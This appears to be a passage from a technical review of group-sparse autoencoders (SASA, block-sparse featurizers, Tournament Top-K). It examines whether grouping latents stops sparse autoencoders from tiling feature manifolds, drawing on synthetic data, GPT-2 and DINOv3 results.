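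A latent can also have a good label even if the network doesn't use it. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The three-to-five-point difference between single latents and groups is therefore a modest advantage for tiles, and it reflects how easily people can describe them rather than how well they match the network.

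## Does applying sparsity to groups of latents remove the tiling?

If autoencoders tile manifolds because the sparsity rule penalizes each latent separately, penalizing whole groups instead should stop the tiling. In 2026, two teams built autoencoders that do this. On synthetic data, one group usually represents a whole manifold, but training still splits some features across groups. The results on real networks are harder to interpret because they mostly measure something other than tiling.

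### One group for a circle

Under group sparsity, each group of latents counts once, however many of its latents are active. If z_g is the list of values in group g, the L1 penalty becomes a sum of norms:

group penalty = λ Σ ‖z_g‖₂

The counterpart of TopK keeps the k groups with the largest norms and sets the others to zero.

A single group of two latents with perpendicular directions can represent the whole unit circle if their values can be negative as well as positive. The group's norm is then 1 at every angle, which a flat dictionary only approaches as the number of tiles goes to infinity. With λ = 0.1, the group's loss is 0.095, the same value that flat dictionaries approach in that limit. The residual has length λ at every angle, so adding another group cannot lower the loss. If sparsity is instead measured by counting active groups, one group reconstructs the circle without error,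 whereas 24 flat tiles with one active leave an error of 0.6 per cent.

Grouping removes the benefit of dividing the circle but doesn't penalize it. If two groups both span the plane and each reconstructs half of the points, the error and the group penalty are the same as with one group. An autoencoder with spare groups could still divide the circle between them.

Grouping also creates an incentive to merge features. Suppose the circle appears together with a one-dimensional feature of size 1 in a perpendicular direction. Representing them in separate groups incurs a penalty of 2 and uses two active groups, while representing them in one group of three latents reduces the penalty to √2 and uses only one. Only the width of the group limits this merging.

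### The Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder

Dalili and Mahdavi call their design the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder, or SASA. Its encoder computes a list of values E_k h for each group k, without a ReLU. A gate keeps the s groups with the largest norms, and each of these adds D_k E_k h to the reconstruction. Training minimises

mean ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ_dim Σ ‖D_k E_k‖_*

where ĥ is the reconstruction and the sum runs over all groups. The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes. A group that returns a plane unchanged has a nuclear norm of 2. The term discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs, so the chosen width only has to be an upper limit.

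It also breaks the tie between one group and two. Any arc of a circle, however short, extends in both dimensions of the plane, so each group needs two dimensions to reconstruct its part of the circle fully. On the unit circle with λ_dim = 0.1, the best single group has an objective of 0.19. If two groups divide the points by which of two perpendicular axes is closer, their best objective is 0.33.

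Theorem 3 in the paper generalises this. It assumes a single feature that fills the sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace, groups of at least d latents, one active group per point, and a λ_dim between 0 and t²/d. Under these assumptions, every optimal solution sends almost all points to the same group, and that group's reconstruction spans exactly the feature subspace.

The guarantee requires the nuclear-norm term as well as the grouping, since the tie remains without that term. The guarantee also weakens for rare features, because the nuclear-norm term does not depend on how often a group fires. If the sphere appeared in one activation out of 1,000, with nothing in the others, the upper limit on λ_dim would be 1,000 times lower. The theorem does not cover a helix, because a helix does not fill a sphere. It also does not show that a gate based on norms picks the right groups when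 several features overlap, a question Dalili and Mahdavi leave for later work.

### Features of known dimension

The most direct test of what causes tiling uses the synthetic circle, sphere and helix on which flat TopK autoencoders learned local latents. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SASA on these shapes, with the same 256 decoder directions and four active at once, but arranged the directions in groups of four. A single group responded across the whole of each shape, and its effective rank matched the embedding dimension. Four latents were enough for a basis in both cases, so a shortage of active latents does not explain the difference.

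They also ran SASA on the synthetic activations that combine four features of 1 to 16 dimensions, this time setting λ_dim = 0 to remove the nuclear norm term. Four groups were active per activation.

| Feature dimension | Groups of 16 per feature | Groups of 8 per feature | Variance explained, groups of 16 | Variance explained, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 97.8% | 91.6% |
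| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 98.9% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| 12 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 97.8% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 95.6% | 83.0% |

With groups of 16, the total budget is 64 active latents. At that budget, flat TopK used about two latents per dimension and did not tile the features, so grouping had little to fix. With groups of 8, the budget is 32, at which flat TopK explained only 47 per cent of the variance of 16-dimensional features. Grouping raised this to 83 per cent, but it lowered the variance explained from 94 to 84 per cent for 12-dimensional features and from 99.6 to 92 per cent for one-dimensional features.

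The group counts can also hide splitting. They give the number of groups needed to span 90 per cent of the feature subspace, so if three groups each span the subspace and divide its points among them, the count is still 1. For the flat dictionary, the researchers counted latents by how much they contributed, which does reveal splitting.

A separate experiment tested how well the nuclear norm adapts groups of ten latents to features of 1 to 8 dimensions. The penalty left the average effective rank near 8 for eight-dimensional features and cut it from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features. That cut is in the right direction, but the groups still used about four dimensions for a feature that has only one.

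### GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with flat TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on GPT-2 Small. All four had 24,576 decoder directions, a target of 120 active latents per token and the same 300 million training tokens. SASA arranged its latents in 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active.

One measure was absorption, which occurs when the latents that normally signal a property activate weakly or not at all on some inputs because other latents represent it there. For example, a weekday latent might not activate on Tuesdays if a separate Tuesday latent also carries the weekday direction. The researchers measured absorption for ten families of words, including weekdays, months, colours, countries and animals. Mean family absorption, which reflects how much other units contribute where the main ones fall short, was 23.9 per cent for SASA and 46.4 per cent for the best flat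 autoencoder.

A tiled family should have high absorption, but so should a family of separate categories, as countries and animals may be. The score also treats a whole group as one unit, so a group has six directions that can keep it active, while a flat latent has one. When the researchers reduced the groups to two latents each, absorption rose to 43.4 per cent, close to the flat result. Two latents are enough to span a circle, so most of SASA's advantage must come from something other than fixing tiled circles.

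SASA also did better when a classifier had to identify individual members of a family, with 86.2 per cent accuracy against 68.9 per cent for up to six latents from the best flat autoencoder. But the test only used latents that fired on at least half of the family's examples, which excludes narrow tiles. With a budget of 24 latents instead of six, accuracy rose to 94.8 per cent for SASA and 86.7 per cent for the best flat autoencoder. This halved the gap, which suggests that the flat autoencoder has much of the information but spreads it over more latents.

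Grouping also made reconstruction worse. The researchers replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted the next token, on a scale from 0 per cent for deleting the activations to 100 per cent for leaving them intact. SASA scored 98.7 per cent and BatchTopK 99.7 per cent, so SASA fell short of 100 per cent by about four times as much. Its groups were also somewhat harder to describe in words than single latents.

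This cost matters for the comparison, because a worse reconstruction is often easier to organise. Results for smaller dictionaries of 12,288 latents make it possible to compare at equal reconstruction instead of equal numbers of active latents:

| Autoencoder | Active latents | Prediction score | Family absorption | Member accuracy, six latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | 60 | 97.3% | 5.5% | 77.7% |
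| SASA | 240 | 99.3% | 36.6% | 68.0% |
| TopK | 60 | 99.2% | 43.4% | 66.1% |
| TopK | 240 | 99.8% | 59.1% | 65.8% |

SASA needs 240 active latents to reconstruct as well as TopK does with 60. At these settings, SASA's advantage in family absorption is 7 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of either figure, and its advantage in member accuracy is 2 points. SASA is clearly ahead only when the classifier may use 24 latents, where it scores 87.6 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent for TopK and 76.9 per cent for Matryoshka.

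SASA's absorption also rises as more groups become active, from 5.5 per cent with ten active groups to 45.7 per cent with 40 in the dictionaries of 24,576 latents. A loose sparsity budget thus seems to let groups share a family, much as it lets flat latents dilute a manifold.

Some groups combine features that an analyst might want to separate. Group 1473 in the GPT-2 dictionary responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional space. Dalili and Mahdavi show its months on a circle, but they fitted the plot to the months' calendar positions. Fitting 12 points from six coordinates would account for about half of the variance by chance, so the plot is weak evidence for a circle.

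They steered Mistral 7B to test whether groups affect its output. Adding a vector from the month group raised the total probability of month names from 5.6 to 78.7 per cent, while a random vector of the same length raised it only to 5.9 per cent. The group therefore influences whether the model names a month, but they did not test moving from one month to another, which a circular feature should allow.

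### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues developed a related family of methods for image models, which they call block-sparse featurizers, where a block is a group of latents. Their argument starts from the sum of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues used, in which an autoencoder has to identify which manifolds are present and where the activation lies on each. Sparsity concerns only which manifolds are present. If each group is either absent or equally likely to be anywhere within a ball, and the noise is Gaussian, the most probable code minimises the reconstruction error plus a constant penalty for each active group, regardless of its position in the ball.

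The three variants differ in how they produce the code:

- The vanilla version has separate encoder and decoder weights and keeps the k groups with the largest norms.
- The Grassmannian version makes the directions in each group perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding, with one learned scale for all groups. It also keeps the k largest.
- The group lasso version subtracts a learned threshold from each group's norm, silences groups that fall below it, and adds the group penalty to the loss.

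None of the three variants has a ReLU. With a ReLU, two perpendicular latents can represent only the quarter of the circle between their directions, so a group of two would still be a tile. A group would need four latents, one for each half-axis, to represent the whole circle. In their plain-language summary, Fel and colleagues say that removing the ReLU matters for all three.

The paper's direct evidence on this point is less clean. SMixAE, another researcher's method from about the same time that also uses multidimensional units, explained an average of 71 per cent of the variance of each synthetic manifold. This rose to 85 per cent after Fel and colleagues removed its leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, and changed how it selects groups. Either change could have caused the improvement.

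Their main comparison does separate the two. The synthetic data have 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them straight segments and half curved manifolds, with four present at a time. The features' embedding dimensions add up to roughly 238, more than the 128 available, so the data involve real superposition, unlike the 48-manifold benchmark. The flat baseline is the vanilla method with groups of one, so it also has no ReLU. For each feature, the researchers scored the flat baseline on as many of its best-fitting latents as the feature has embedding dimensions. Those latents explained about 53 per cent of the variance, compared with 93 to 97 per cent for a single group in the three variants.

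Signed latents can take negative values, so two of them could have spanned a circle, and the low score can't be due to needing separate latents for the two halves of each axis. But an average of 53 per cent is surprisingly low when half of the features are straight segments. If the flat dictionary recovered all the segments perfectly, it explained only about 6 per cent of the variance of the curved features. Otherwise, it must have failed on many segments too, which tiling would not explain.

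### Description length and dimension in DINOv3

The true features of DINOv3, an image model from Meta, are unknown, so Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries by description length. Grouping saves bits because the description has to identify only the active groups, not each active latent. Identifying 16 active groups out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each group has four latents, identifying the same 64 latents individually out of 32,768 takes about 664 bits. But grouping also adds bits, because the description must include a value for every latent in an active group, even if that latent isn't useful.

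With reconstruction error allowed to reach 20 per cent of the variance, the Grassmannian version had its shortest descriptions with groups of two to four latents, so grouping shortened the description at every setting. For the vanilla version, the best group size ranged from one to three, so in some settings grouping brought no gain. The dictionaries being compared differ in size because the number of groups is fixed, so one with groups of four has four times as many directions as the flat one. The description length does include a penalty for the larger dictionary.

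The researchers then measured how many dimensions the groups use with stable rank, which is 1 if a group varies along a single direction and equals the group's width if it varies equally along all its directions. The average levelled off near three, even for groups of 16, and Fel and colleagues conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions.

That number depends on the measure. Stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. Effective rank gives them more, and by that measure the vanilla and Grassmannian groups of 16 used about 60 to 66 per cent of their width, or roughly ten dimensions. A rank above 1 also doesn't show that a feature is multidimensional. Three unrelated one-dimensional features in one group would have a rank of three, and the incentive to combine features makes this plausible.

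In DINOv3, the researchers also mapped where each unit was active in an image, and the maps for groups of four latents were about five times smoother than those for single latents. This difference doesn't show that grouping removes tiling, because single latents would have rougher maps whether they tiled a manifold or formed a basis for it. Tiling would make the maps rough because neighbouring image patches at different points on the manifold would activate different latents. A basis for a circle, for example, would also give rougher maps for single latents, since each coordinate rises and falls as the position changes while the norm of the pair stays constant.

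### An outside test

Both teams evaluated their own methods, but *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tests the Grassmannian version independently. It uses similar synthetic data, again with 128 features and four present at a time, and favourable settings of 256 groups of three latents with four groups active. The best-matching group explained 77 per cent of a feature's variance on average, well below the 93 to 97 per cent that the original paper reports for its best settings.

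Merging the latents of an equally large flat autoencoder after training reached 65 per cent with the better of two methods, 12 percentage points below grouping during training. When the features' appearances were correlated, merging fell to 59 per cent, while grouping during training stayed at 77. Merging relies on which latents fire together, which is misleading when features are correlated.

The groups still split some features. Across ten training runs, each feature either needed one or two groups to explain 80 per cent of its variance or remained unrecovered even with eight. Segments, spheres, helices and tori almost always fitted into one group, while the other shapes, including circles, varied from run to run. Having exactly as many groups as features did not reduce the splitting. Raising the number of active groups from four to eight caused every feature to split.

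Jerpelea and Ananthram compare this to tiling, but the split has a different form. The two groups that share a feature tend to be nearly perpendicular, so each represents some of the feature's dimensions over much of the manifold instead of all of them over one stretch. Both groups begin to represent the feature early in training, around the third pass through the data, and then diverge as each learns what the other misses. Every feature fitted into a single group in at least one run, so a single-group solution exists for each feature, but training sometimes fails to reach it.

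That suggests a fix in training. Their rule, Tournament Top-K, prevents a group from firing together with a stronger one whose subspace overlaps its own, and whichever group wins more often ends up representing the feature. This raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent on the correlated data. The same group sparsity gives different results depending on how training assigns features to groups, so the sparsity rule is only part of the problem.

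Choosing the width in advance causes other problems. With groups of three, up to three straight features ended up in one group. Mixing widths from one to three should have solved this, and the researchers calculated that the right assignment would have a lower loss, but training did not find it. Wider groups tend to have larger norms, so they are selected when narrower ones should be. Dividing by the expected norm favoured the narrow groups too much. On DINOv3 and CLIP, another image model, most features were spread over several groups, and the researchers had to remove quite a few groups at once to see an effect.

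### What a clean test would hold fixed

In the GPT-2 comparison, SASA groups latents, but it also has a nuclear-norm term, normalised inputs and a gradual start to training, all of which the flat autoencoders lack. A clean test would use the same data, encoder, initialisation, training schedule, and total numbers of decoder directions and active latents for grouped and flat autoencoders, with signed values throughout and no nuclear norm. It would change only whether the selection ranks individual latents or groups. Because groups reconstruct less well at equal sparsity, the test would also need a second comparison at equal reconstruction error.

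Adding a ReLU to both versions would give four combinations and show how much of the effect is due to signed values. The experiment would measure each unit's receptive field on a known manifold and the number of units that represent the manifold, counted by their contributions and not by their span. The vanilla featurizer with groups of one, two and four already provides most of this design on synthetic data. On a real network, the temperature and character-count manifolds would be good candidates, since there is evidence that the model uses the values between tiles. Both are in language models, which may matter because Fel and colleagues suspect that group sparsity suits language less well than images.
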